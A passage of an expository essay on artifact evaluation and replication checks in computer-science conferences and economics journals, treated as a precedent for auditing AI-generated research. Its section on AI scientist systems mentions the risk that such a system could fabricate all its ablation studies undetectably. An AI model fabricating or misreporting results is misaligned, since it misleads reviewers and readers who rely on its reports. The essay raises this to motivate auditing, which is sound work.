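# Artifact Evaluation and Code Review of Human Research as a Precedent for Auditing AI Research

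## What does it mean to check the computation behind a paper?

In artifact evaluation, people who had no part in writing a research paper review the digital objects behind it, called artifacts. These include code, data, scripts and trained models. The reviewers check whether outsiders can obtain the artifacts, whether they work and whether they produce the results in the paper. Computer-science conferences run such reviews through volunteer committees and mark successful papers with badges. In economics, some journals employ data editors, who check authors' data and code before publication. Other researchers have taken published code and tried to run it. All of them check whether the computer did what the authors describe, which ordinary peer reviewers mostly do not.

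The idea of checking the computation behind a paper is older than artifact evaluation committees. From about 1990, Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who made pictures of the ground below from seismic recordings, required his doctoral students to leave their theses in a state that let a colleague rebuild the figures with a single command. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to a paper that Claerbout's group presented in 1992. The result in seismic work is a picture made by software, so a reader without the software can check very little. Buckheit and Donoho, who adopted the idea from Claerbout, wrote in 1995 that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures.

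*CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes the same difficulty as an inverse problem. A laboratory condenses a large, untidy collection of materials into a static PDF, and nobody can reconstruct the materials from the PDF.

### Why reviewers seldom see the code

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks its peer reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality includes whether the evidence supports the claims, and clarity includes whether an expert could reproduce the results from the paper. Reviewers can judge both from the text, and none of the criteria requires them to run a program. Medical journals work in much the same way. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, written from the standpoint of statisticians who review for these journals, says that because journals rarely require data and code, a statistical reviewer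 cannot vouch that the programming was correct.

Habit also keeps some reviewers from asking for data. In *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, an interview study, one reviewer said they had never asked authors for data, because "if the conference is not asking then why should I ask to share?" The reviewer read the methods section closely instead.

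Checking code also takes time. Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, treat peer review as a problem of allocating attention. A reviewer can criticise an introduction just by reading it, but criticising the code requires installing it, learning its context and spending hours on it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) makes the same observation about AI research, even when authors share their code. At ICSE, a major software-engineering conference, artifact evaluation is voluntary and begins only after the committee has accepted the paper, so it cannot affect that decision. Treude and colleagues add that generative AI has made polished prose easy to produce, so polish is now a weaker sign of rigour. They argue this without measuring it, but it is hard to see why it would be false. They also concede that the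 same tools can produce a tidy, well-documented repository with little value as evidence.

The code behind a paper sometimes contains a decisive detail that the paper doesn't show. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a large project of the Institute for Replication, lists coding errors, mismatches between code and article, and choices in the code that the article never discusses as things people can find once they have the files. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert praised an AI reviewer for examining the code and finding a computational bias that, in the expert's opinion, no reviewer could have found from the manuscript alone.

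### A ladder of checks

"Checking the computation" can mean at least six things, and a paper may pass one check and fail another. In a hypothetical paper, researchers train a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within thirty days of going home. The main table shows that an older statistical method classifies 78% of the patients correctly and the new model 84%. The paper's conclusion depends entirely on this six-point difference.

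An outsider first needs the files. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for use in the study or that the experiment generated. In the hospital example, the training script, the patient records and the saved model would all count. Economists and political scientists call the deposited bundle of data, code and instructions a replication package. Availability alone is a modest requirement. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, will in principle give its availability badge to an artifact that does not run or even contradicts part of the paper. Privacy rules might well prevent the hospital study's authors from sharing the real records. They could then deposit an artificial dataset with the same columns, but nobody should expect to get 84% on it.

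Once the outsider has the files, they can try re-execution, which means running the authors' code on the authors' data. The script may stop at once because it looks for a folder on the first author's laptop, or because it needs a library version that is no longer available. Conventions differ on how much the outsider may repair before calling this a failure, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. Under CODECHECK, Nüst and Eglen's scheme in which an independent person runs a paper's code and writes a certificate, that person should report the problem to the author and wait for a fix. The Institute for Replication's teams fixed paths and added missing packages themselves, and counted neither problem as a failure. In *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025) allowed their researchers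 up to 40 hours per model and let them modify the code or write what was missing.

If the script finishes, the outsider compares its output with the table. This comparison tests computational reproducibility, often just called reproducibility. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines it as obtaining consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis, and adds that nearly bitwise agreement can be expected in many cases. Model training often starts from random numbers, though, so a rerun might return 83.6% where the table has 84%. ACM's policy accepts differences within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, provided that the main claims still hold. A rerun that returned 83.6% and 78% would pass, but one that returned 80% and 79% would be difficult to defend because most of the gap between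 the two figures would be gone.

Even if the deposited code reproduces a paper's number, it may not be the code that originally produced it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) distinguishes the two and points out that the usual badges for working artifacts certify only that the code can produce the results. The hospital team might have copied its 84% from an earlier version of the script, lost that version, and later adjusted the deposited one until it gave the same figure. Only provenance, a record of which inputs, code and settings produced an output, could show what happened.

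The code may also be wrong. For example, the authors may write that they excluded patients with no follow-up record, while the script counts those patients as "did not return". Every rerun will still give 84%, because it repeats the same mistake. CODECHECK covers only *verification*, which checks that code generates the output its authors attribute to it. It does not cover *validation*, which checks that the code implements the right algorithm for the research problem. Nüst and Eglen borrow both terms from Stodden and colleagues.

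To catch the miscounted patients, someone has to compare the script with the article or rebuild the analysis. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, call the second approach recreate reproducibility. The checker works from the paper's description and the same data source, but without the original code, the exact dataset, or both. The original code is still needed, because if the rebuilt analysis gives 80%, the two teams disagree without knowing why. Donoho and colleagues argued in 2009 that teams can explain such a disagreement only by comparing their code and data in detail.

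Correct code still embodies choices that a different team might have made differently, such as whether to use thirty days or twenty-eight, how carefully to tune the older method compared with the new one, and whether to include very short stays in the data. A result is robust if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. Dreber and Johannesson allow anything from a few alternative analyses to a "multiverse" analysis, which runs every combination of plausible choices. A checker who wants the six points to vanish can keep trying specifications until they do, and the Institute for Replication warns its teams against this. *A Protocol for Structured Robustness Reproductions and Replicability Assessments* (Ankel-Peters, Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) has checkers do the computational reproduction first and then write down their robustness tests before running any of them.

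The last check is for replicability, which is whether the result appears again in new data, such as next year's patients or patients in another country. Dreber and Johannesson call replicability direct when the new study keeps the original design and analysis, and conceptual when it tests the same hypothesis in another way. They also distinguish between new data from the same population, a similar one and a different one. If the model scores only 79% elsewhere, the authors may not have made a mistake, because the hospitals may differ in ways nobody thought to record. The National Academies' committee therefore warns that replication may not have a pass-or-fail answer, and that it is often better to judge the degree to which one result replicates another.

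The ladder ranks checks roughly by how much new work each requires, but a check does not always depend on the ones below it. Independent teams may confirm a finding in new data after the original code has been lost, and a table may be worthless even if rerunning the code reproduces it exactly. The lower checks are useful largely because the highest one is often impractical. Epidemiological studies are expensive, and nobody can repeat an outbreak, so Peng and colleagues proposed reproducibility in 2006 as an attainable minimum standard.

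### Two words that changed places

The older literature uses "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Barba found that some authors use them interchangeably and that the rest split into two groups with opposite definitions. Claerbout, Donoho and Peng used "reproducible" for results that others can regenerate from the same data and code. The earliest direct reversal Barba could find was in a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper by Drummond, who gave almost no reason for it. ACM's 2016 badging policy also used the reversed sense. It took its definitions from the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), which defines repeatability and reproducibility for physical measurements but has no entry for replicability.

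ACM's Publications Board later swapped the two definitions. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the National Information Standards Organization had recommended that computing adopt the wider research community's usage.

| How another team obtained the main results | ACM badge issued up to 14 May 2020 (version 1.0) | ACM badge issued since (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| With the help of the authors' artifacts | Results Replicated | Results Reproduced |
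| Without the authors' artifacts | Results Reproduced | Results Replicated |

ACM promised to note the history on each paper's citation page but did not change the original documents, so old PDFs still use the old term. The archived page for version 1.0 is also inconsistent. ACM seems to have edited its list of definitions after the swap but not the badge descriptions further down, so the list defines "reproducibility" as getting the result with the authors' artifacts, while the badge description defines it as getting the result without them. According to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey centred on high-performance computing, most published work still relied on the outdated ACM definitions. With any computing paper, it is safer to find out whose code the checkers ran than to rely on the term.

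ACM and the National Academies still define replication slightly differently. ACM's "replicated" requires independently developed artifacts, while the National Academies' "replicability" requires newly collected data. A team that rewrote the hospital model from scratch and ran it on the original records could meet ACM's definition but not the National Academies'. Rerunning a "replication package" on its own data tests reproducibility, despite the name. The name comes from political scientists' long-standing use of "replication" for the whole subject, as in Gary King's 1995 article on the "replication standard".

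### AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system chooses or receives a research question, runs the experiments and writes the paper with little human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides this work into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review, and compares seven systems by how much of each stage they automate. The AI Scientist, one of the earliest, filled in fixed code templates. Its second version drops the templates and searches a branching tree of possible experiments. Agent Laboratory lets a person give feedback at any stage, and Robin, which looks for drug candidates, proposes hypotheses that human researchers then test in a laboratory. By 2025, the main ACL conference and workshops at ICLR, both established AI venues, had accepted papers from such systems, with varying amounts of human involvement.

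Auditors of AI-generated research look to the practices used for human research because the manuscript is an even less reliable guide to the underlying computation when an AI system produced the work. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), written by the developers of one such system, gives an extreme case. If the system had fabricated all its ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes), an AI reviewer that reads only the text could not tell. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the code and the logs of the entire research process along with the paper.

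Auditors have begun to make checks like those on the ladder. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that compares the claims in an agent-written paper with its repository, both by reading the code and by running it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides the job into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data at the start of the analysis. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a narrower audit, which checked whether the functions named in a generated report exist in the source files and whether its parameter values match the configuration. A report could pass both of these checks even if the script it accurately describes miscounts patients.

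## How do computer-science conferences evaluate artifacts, and what do their badges certify?

SIGMOD, a leading database conference, introduced "experimental repeatability requirements" in 2008. In 2011, the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE introduced a process called "artifact evaluation", in which a dedicated committee examined artifacts and awarded an "artifact evaluated" badge to papers that passed. D’Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, know of no earlier process under that name. OOPSLA, a programming-languages conference, introduced a badge in 2013 for artifacts that were consistent, complete, well documented and easy to reuse.

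During the same decade, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting showed why conferences might want such committees. They tried to obtain and build the software behind published papers in computer systems, and often could not find, compile or run it with reasonable effort. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, report that Collberg and Proebsting could compile the code within 30 minutes for 32% of papers. Collberg and Proebsting did not check whether the programs produced the published results, which is a harder test than compiling.

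Committees then spread to other fields. The security conferences WiSec and ACSAC set them up in 2017, the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2019, and USENIX Security in 2020. Meanwhile, ACM, which publishes the proceedings of many of these conferences, introduced a common set of five badges to replace the ones most of them had designed themselves.

### What each badge requires

| ACM badge | Requirement |
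|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Anyone can retrieve the artifacts from a permanent location |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifacts are documented, consistent with the paper, complete and runnable, and include evidence of verification and validation |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifacts are functional and also make reuse and adaptation easier |
| Results Reproduced | People other than the authors have obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts |
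| Results Replicated | People other than the authors have obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts |

A committee normally handles only some of these badges. Winter, Timperley and colleagues point out in *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* that "Available" requires no evaluation, only suitable storage, and that "Replicated" requires an independent study. Many committees award "Reproduced", but researchers still debate whether they may, because ACM's definition refers to a subsequent study and a few weeks of volunteer testing may not count as one.

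The badges are independent of one another. Authors can give evaluators their code privately and never publish it, so a paper can have the "Reproduced" badge without the "Available" badge.

ACM's badge definitions leave much to each conference's judgement. Its policy suggests that a functional artifact should be complete, but D'Elia and colleagues report that many venues, including EuroSys, ask only for a minimal working example. USENIX Security's 2023 rules, published on the website secartifacts, are stricter as written. Under them, evaluators check whether the artifact includes all the key components the paper describes, along with the scripts and data needed to run its experiments. ACM also does not specify whether good instructions for running a program make up for undocumented source code, or how many results count as the "main" ones. D'Elia and colleagues call this a "hidden curriculum"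 that only people with experience of several evaluations are likely to know. EuroSys now gives authors and evaluators a checklist for each badge, which probably makes its own decisions more consistent, but another conference may still use different tests for a badge with the same name.

### One artifact's way through EuroSys

EuroSys, a large conference on computer systems, has run artifact evaluation since 2021 and uses three of the badges: "Available", "Functional" and "Reproduced". Suppose the 2022 edition has accepted a paper whose authors claim that, on ten machines, their new storage system handles twice as many requests per second as an older one. Solal Pirelli, one of that year's four co-chairs, gives the timetable in a SIGOPS blog post, *Artifact evaluation, present and future*.

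When their paper is accepted, the authors receive an invitation to submit an artifact. They have six days to register and six more to submit the code and data, the accepted paper and an artifact appendix. They also state which badges they want. The appendix describes the hardware and software the artifact needs and lists the main claims it supports. For each claim, it explains how to run the experiment and compare the output with the paper. For the storage system, one entry might name a script that runs both systems for an hour and prints their request rates.

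About three evaluators, typically graduate students or other early-career researchers, examine each artifact. They spend the first ten days "kicking the tires", which means installing the software and checking that a full evaluation is possible. At this stage they find problems such as a forgotten data file or an installation script that fails outside the authors' laboratory. They exchange messages with the authors through the submission site while remaining anonymous. If an evaluator lacks the right equipment, the chairs can reassign the artifact.

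Few evaluators own ten suitable machines, so they might borrow them from CloudLab or Chameleon, two computing services for academic researchers. If the experiment needs rarer hardware, they may have to log in to the authors' own cluster. D'Elia and colleagues acknowledge that this raises concerns about objectivity, since the authors control the machines that evaluators use to check their work. The security conference IEEE S&P has since required evaluators to test code on public research infrastructure whenever possible.

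The full evaluation lasts a little over a month. Each evaluator runs the experiments in the appendix and gives a yes-or-no verdict on every badge the authors requested. The authors see each review as soon as it is submitted, and they can repair the code or rewrite the appendix before the deadline to try to change the verdict. SIGOPS describes the process as less adversarial than peer review, which matters when evaluators are checking for deliberate manipulation.

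ACM's tolerance for small differences matters here because even room temperature can alter a processor's speed. The evaluators would probably accept a storage system 1.9 times as fast as the old one, but at 1.5 times they would have to use their judgement.

The evaluators then agree on which badges to award, sometimes on condition that the authors make further changes. The authors deposit the final artifact in an archive such as Zenodo, which assigns it a permanent identifier. The published paper carries the badges on its first page and the appendix at the end. Evaluators need to check the deposited version too, because D'Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally remove key scripts or data while tidying up.

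In 2022, evaluators found bugs that led some authors to make small changes to the results in their papers, although none of the bugs invalidated a claim. Evaluators had 47 days between artifact submission and the final decision that year, but about 20 in 2025, which left them less time to find such bugs.

### How many papers earn the badges

| EuroSys edition | Accepted papers | Artifacts submitted | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
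|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 |

D'Elia and colleagues average the yearly rates and find that 58% of accepted papers took part in artifact evaluation and about 28% earned the "Reproduced" badge. Pooling the papers from all five years gives slightly lower figures, 56% and 26%, because the largest editions had below-average rates.

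Their introduction, however, says without explanation that "around 50%" of accepted papers are considered reproducible. The share of accepted papers with a "Reproduced" badge is 28%. The higher figure probably uses a different denominator, since an average of 47% of *submitted artifacts* earned that badge. It may also refer loosely to the "Functional" badge, which an average of 47% of accepted papers received. Elsewhere, the authors describe the 47% as the share of participating papers that applied for "Reproduced", but their table contradicts this. For 2025 they give 46.7%, which is the 21 badges awarded divided by the 45 artifacts submitted.

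The success rates in the same table imply that authors applied for "Reproduced" roughly 110 times over the five years and succeeded 75 times. Most of the 218 papers without the badge were therefore never submitted for it, so a missing badge usually does not mean a failed evaluation. Authors may have lacked time, used confidential data or not cared. Failure was common only in 2023, when 8 of about 20 applications succeeded. D'Elia and colleagues attribute that year's drop to very long experiments, scarce hardware and badly packaged artifacts.

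### Authors choose the claims

The badge also depends on which claims the authors put in the appendix. Suppose the storage paper also claims that the system never loses data in a crash, but the appendix lists only the speed comparison. The evaluators could reproduce the speed result and award the badge without testing the crash claim. ACM's definition requires them to obtain the main results but does not explicitly require them to test every one. D'Elia and colleagues say that in most cases evaluators run only some of a paper's experiments.

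The paper's original reviewers are best placed to notice the omission, because they have judged the paper's scientific contribution and know what evidence they would expect. At EuroSys they work separately from the artifact committee and do not pass on those expectations. Evaluators have several times asked authors why an artifact left out parts of the paper that seemed important. The chairs could do little more than mediate, since they had not studied the papers closely enough to rule on the question. Readers can compare the appendix with the paper themselves, but the badge on the first page does not show how many of the paper's claims the appendix covers.

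As a simple fix, D'Elia and colleagues propose that reviewers list the claims and core results they expect the artifact to support, and that the conference forward the list to the evaluators. In a stronger version, authors would commit to a list when they submit the paper, and a failed evaluation would send the paper back to its reviewers, who would decide whether to keep it. USENIX Security already requires authors to make artifacts available unless they have a compelling reason not to, and formal-verification conferences require papers about tools to pass evaluation. D'Elia and colleagues would eventually expect academic papers to have artifacts that are available, and later functional, but they consider reproducibility too elusive to require.

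### Do badges predict quality?

Winter and colleagues compared badged and unbadged work in 3,650 articles on software engineering and programming languages, published between 2011 and 2020 at 64 venues (counting each year of a conference separately). They first asked whether articles with artifacts attracted more citations. They compared articles within each venue so that older papers would not have an advantage, and accounted for paper length and open access where these affected citations. They found no general gain. The only significant differences were among short papers at two venues, where the more-cited papers had artifacts but no badges. Going through evaluation is therefore unlikely to bring a paper more citations.

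The "Available" badge did much better at its own purpose. Among articles that linked to an artifact, Winter and colleagues could find no working link for 0.4% of those with the badge and 9.7% of those without it. Part of the gap may come from age, because the badge dates only from 2017 and older links have had longer to break, but the badge's storage rules are a more direct explanation. They push authors towards permanent identifiers, and 1% of links that used these had broken, compared with about 23% of links to university and other institutional websites. D'Elia and colleagues checked EuroSys artifacts in March 2025 and found that all but two of those with "Available" badges were still accessible. Zenodo, a recommended archive, had removed one of the two at the uploader's request.

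Winter and colleagues found weaker signs that evaluated artifacts were better in other ways. Their code repositories showed somewhat more activity after publication, and their README files averaged 1,389 words, compared with 645 for unevaluated artifacts. Evidence on reuse was mixed, since researchers outside the original team linked to slightly more of the evaluated artifacts, but more articles linked to the unevaluated ones. These comparisons don't show that evaluation caused the differences, because authors with well-kept code may be more willing to submit it for evaluation.

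A more demanding test is to run the code. Olszewski and colleagues identified 744 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found code for 298 of them, searching authors' websites when a paper gave no link. They allowed up to an hour to set up or debug each artifact and up to ten hours to train a model, and they counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. About 56% of the artifacts did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked inputs or useful outputs, including one that was meant to show a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". Only 20% produced the claimed results, or about 8% of all the papers.

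Later papers disagree about whether this study found that committees helped, and its findings give some support to both readings. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the share of papers with code before 2020 and the share from 2020 onwards (p = 0.068), and concluded that committees had "yet to achieve their intended goals". But they also saw that artifacts submitted to the USENIX Security committee ran more often than artifacts that authors had not submitted, although there were too few to test for significance.

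The first comparison cannot support such a broad conclusion. USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences with a committee during those years, so most of the "after" group came from conferences that had none. The comparison also tested whether authors shared code, while a committee mainly examines whether shared code works. A p-value of 0.068 is also not evidence that nothing changed. The 2023 study therefore leaves open whether committees help, though it offers weak evidence that evaluated code works better.

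The 2025 follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, offers a better test. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four smaller conferences, including ACSAC and WiSec, and found 579 with artifacts. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than unevaluated ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points worse to 27 points better, which is too wide to show a benefit or to rule out a fairly large one.

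Olszewski and colleagues think the difference comes from how the committees work. ACSAC's evaluators and authors correspond for about a month, much as at EuroSys, while WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and report the outcome. This explanation is plausible, since an author who hears about a missing file can supply it, but two conferences are not enough to establish it. WiSec specialises in wireless and mobile security, where code may need unusual equipment, and the authors who volunteer for evaluation may have had better code to begin with. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that evaluated artifacts run more often at some conferences. They do not show that committees lead more authors to share code, or how much of the improvement comes from the evaluation itself.

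The follow-up does suggest that artifacts with higher badges are more likely to run. Among artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec since 2017, Olszewski and colleagues could run about 15% of those that authors had not submitted for evaluation, just over half of those with "Functional" badges and nearly two-thirds of those with "Reproduced" badges. The last group had only 22 artifacts, and about a quarter of them did not run. The main obstacles were special hardware and data that the authors had not released.

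Some badges seemed clearly wrong. One paper had all three, but the only code online was for its supplementary figures, and another had an "Available" badge with a link to an empty repository. Other badges were lower than the artifacts deserved. One paper had only a "Functional" badge, perhaps because its authors had not asked for more, but the researchers reproduced every claim in it.

Even a correct badge records a test done around the time of publication, often with the authors available to help. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) later tried to use 97 badged artifacts from ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, some from 2020 and the rest from a more recent year. The researchers followed the published instructions and could search the web or use AI tools, but they did not contact the artifacts'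 authors and generally stopped after an hour.

*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), a news article from the researchers' own institute, reports that 12 artifacts were missing or incomplete and 23 more needed hardware or software that other researchers might not easily obtain. Of the remaining 62, the team got 43 running within an hour, and 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. Mirkovic and colleagues report the 43 as 44% of the whole sample. The success rate was 69% among the artifacts they could try, which is the better guide for someone with the right equipment. The study had no unbadged comparison group and did not assess the papers' scientific claims, so it measures only how usable badged artifacts remain.

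Three of the artifacts had stopped working within four months of their evaluation, as the software around them changed. Mirkovic and Balenson therefore propose "living artifacts", in which an archive preserves the published version and other researchers maintain updated copies linked to it. People building on the work could use the latest copy, but anyone checking the original paper would still need the preserved version, because maintainers may have changed the code that produced its results.

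## How do economics journals rerun replication packages before publication?

At most computer-science conferences, authors choose whether to have their artifacts evaluated, but some economics journals require a check. The journals of the American Economic Association (AEA), including the *American Economic Review*, will not give final acceptance to a paper that contains computations until a data editor's staff have examined its replication package and, where they can, run it. This arrangement took more than thirty years to develop. Journals first asked authors for their files, later required them, and then began running the code.

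### Archives that journals did not check

*Replication in Empirical Economics* (Dewald, Thursby and Anderson, 1986) describes a two-year project to collect programs and data from authors in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* and reproduce their published results. Only about a third of the authors asked supplied material. The paper concluded that inadvertent errors in published articles were commonplace. Most were small and few changed a paper's conclusions, although authors with tidy files were probably more willing to send them.

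Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, report that Dewald and colleagues replicated 7 of 54 papers, while McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006) report 2 of 54. The lower count may reflect a stricter definition of success. By either count, Dewald and colleagues failed to replicate at least 47 papers, even though they had the files and could ask the authors for help.

According to McCullough and colleagues, most journals did nothing in response, but a few began to require data and code. McCullough and colleagues then tested the archive of the same *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*. Chang and Li report that McCullough's team reproduced 14 of 186 papers. The archive held both data and code for only 62 of them, and the success rate among those was 23%. McCullough's team recommended procedures for fixing the archive, and the editors adopted a few. McCullough's follow-up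 article, *Got Replicability?*, found that the new procedures did not work.

In 2003, McCullough and Vinod tried to replicate the articles in a single issue of the *American Economic Review* and could replicate only one. Ben Bernanke, then the journal's editor, responded by requiring authors to submit data and code, and several other leading journals followed.

Chang and Li, two economists at US government agencies, tested what these requirements had achieved. They fixed their method in advance, then searched 13 well-regarded journals from July 2008 to October 2013 for papers with a main result about US gross domestic product. They found 67, six of which relied entirely on confidential data. For the other 61, they checked the journal's archive and the authors' websites, then wrote to the authors one at a time.

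Chang and Li deliberately used a lenient standard for success. If a paper estimated that each extra dollar of government spending raised output by two dollars, any estimate above one dollar counted as a success, because it supported the same qualitative conclusion. They succeeded with 22 of the 67 papers using only the authors' written instructions, and with 29 in total after getting the authors' help. They put the final rate at 29 of 59, or 49%, after excluding the papers with confidential data and two that needed software they did not own.

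Chang and Li never obtained the data and code for 21 of the 30 papers that failed. For the other nine, they had the files but still could not reproduce the result. A journal could have prevented most of these failures by checking that the files had arrived, but somebody would have had to run the code to find the other nine.

The requirement did increase sharing. Chang and Li obtained files for 29 of 35 papers (83%) in journals that required them, compared with 11 of 26 (42%) in journals that did not. They also reproduced 59% of papers from the first group and 21% from the second. The requirement may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of journals may have differed in other ways. Six papers covered by the requirement still had no files, and Chang and Li inferred that editorial offices did not enforce it strictly. They could not rule out exemptions, because the archives did not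 list any.

Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, reran articles from *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, an AEA journal that has had a data availability policy since 2005. They call their success rate "relatively moderate". Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*, write that the AEA's early policy made replication packages more available but not necessarily more reproducible, and that in several studies at least half of the packages failed to reproduce their papers fully.

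### The American Economic Association's check, step by step

In 2018 the AEA appointed the economist Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor. The next year his LDI Replication Lab at Cornell University began checking packages before publication. The checks cover any article with a statistical analysis or simulation. Short articles in the association's *Papers and Proceedings* receive a more limited check, according to the AEA Data Editor's 2025 checklist for those articles.

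Suppose the *American Economic Review* has conditionally accepted a paper on whether a higher minimum wage reduced teenage employment. The editor intends to publish it once the authors meet the remaining conditions. The authors combined public employment figures for several hundred counties with their own survey of shop managers.

One of the conditions is a replication package. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* asks for the raw data, the cleaned data used in the analysis, and the programs for cleaning and analysis. Because these authors ran a survey, they must also supply the questionnaire. They put everything, unzipped, into a draft deposit. Most authors would use the association's own repository, where the data editor automatically has access to drafts.

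The package needs a README, a document that explains how to use it. The README lists the software versions, the hardware and the expected running time, describes every step, and identifies which program produces each table or figure. The AEA encourages a master script that runs all the programs in order, but accepts precise instructions instead.

The authors also have to document where the data came from. For the county figures, they would name the source and explain how an independent researcher could obtain the same data, including the likely cost and how long it would take. They must do this even if the package includes the data. Otherwise, a package could begin with a cleaned spreadsheet of unknown origin, and a rerun would reproduce every table without showing how the spreadsheet was made.

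A student assistant then takes on the package. Most of the assistants are Cornell undergraduates, who train for about 20 hours and work under the supervision of the data editor and senior staff. Vilhuber and colleagues describe three practice cases, which give a good idea of the faults that assistants meet:

- An invented article has one table, and its code needs an add-on package that the authors forgot to mention. The code also needs a public dataset that the authors may not redistribute, so the trainee has to download it.
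- A real article comes without the code for cleaning its data or for some of its figures. Vilhuber and colleagues say that missing code is a "surprisingly frequent problem".
- Another real article uses confidential records from Scandinavia. The trainee reads the README and the article, checks whether the authors have documented every source, and writes the report without running any code.

For the minimum-wage paper, the assistant would check the data documentation, look for the code behind each table, figure and number in the text, and run it. If the code stopped because of a missing add-on, the assistant could install it. Trainees learn to record both the problem and the solution, so that the authors learn of the fault even if the rerun succeeds.

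The lab sends the authors a report that separates required changes from suggestions. The authors correct the deposit, reply to the report and resubmit. The lab does not always rerun the code after a resubmission. According to *AEA: Revision reports after author resubmission*, the Labor Dynamics Institute's guide for the lab's assistants, a rerun is likely if the required changes concerned the code, the replication steps or the findings. If they concerned only data citations or the README, the assistant should not need to run anything.

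Once the data editor accepts the deposit, it becomes the paper's version of record, and authors can change it only under a separate revision policy. The data editor has more leverage than a conference's evaluators because authors still need final acceptance during the check.

### Confidential data and slow code

Much of economics relies on tax files, company accounts and other records that researchers may use but not publish. Suppose the minimum-wage study had also used payroll records from a state agency. Its authors would still have to publish their code, including the code that cleaned the records, and explain how others could apply for access. An offer to share data "upon request" generally does not satisfy the policy if the authors would decide on the requests.

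The authors also tell the data editor whether they can send a private copy of the data for the check. Vilhuber and colleagues report that authors regularly send one. The AEA Data Editor's *Licensing Guidance* says that authors may sometimes be able to share even data that belong to somebody else for this purpose. Vilhuber and colleagues point out that a check before publication may be the only chance anyone has to rerun an analysis of restricted data.

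If the data cannot leave the place that holds them, someone with access can run the code there. Vilhuber (2025), in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, a talk on his lab's experience, says that third parties do this about a dozen times a year, following the AEA's protocol. He raises the objection that readers have to trust a person whom neither they nor the journal can observe, and answers it with a combination of trust, openness about the procedure and common methods. He also describes a more technical approach, in which the computing platform signs the results together with a record of how it produced them.

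Sometimes nobody outside the team can run the code, so the assistant can only examine the documents, as in the Scandinavian practice case. Two papers in the same issue may therefore both have accepted packages even though the lab reran only one. A reader would need to know whether the lab reran the code before treating acceptance as evidence that the numbers reproduce.

In his April 2025 talk, Vilhuber listed the exceptions to the AEA's policy as "None", but added that data researchers do not control were a grey zone. In February 2026 the AEA issued a revised policy that replaced all earlier versions. Rousseau (2026) writes in the association's notice to members, *Call for Papers and Other Announcements*, that the revision is meant to clarify the archival requirements and the conditions for adjusting them. Under the new policy, authors who cannot publish their data must keep the data and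 code for at least five years after publication, give reasonable help to anyone trying to replicate the work, publish the code, and document the data's source with contact details. In rare cases the data editor and the journal editor can relax even these duties. They must then say so in the article's acknowledgements, and the authors must still disclose the source to the data editor.

Even when the lab has permission to run slow or expensive code, it may not have the time. The README includes an estimate of the running time so that the lab knows in advance. Under the policy, authors should also tell the data editor if they used unusual or costly software. They should generally include the cleaned data unless others could recreate it within a reasonable time, so an assistant can often skip a slow cleaning stage and start from its output.

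The lab may not finish rerunning a slow analysis. In the report template, the AEA Data Editor tells assistants always to check whether the code can run when the data are present, but to carry out the replication steps only if they have enough time. If they skip those steps, they must explain why. So for a model that takes weeks to solve, the lab may have confirmed little more than that the program starts.

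### How many packages come back

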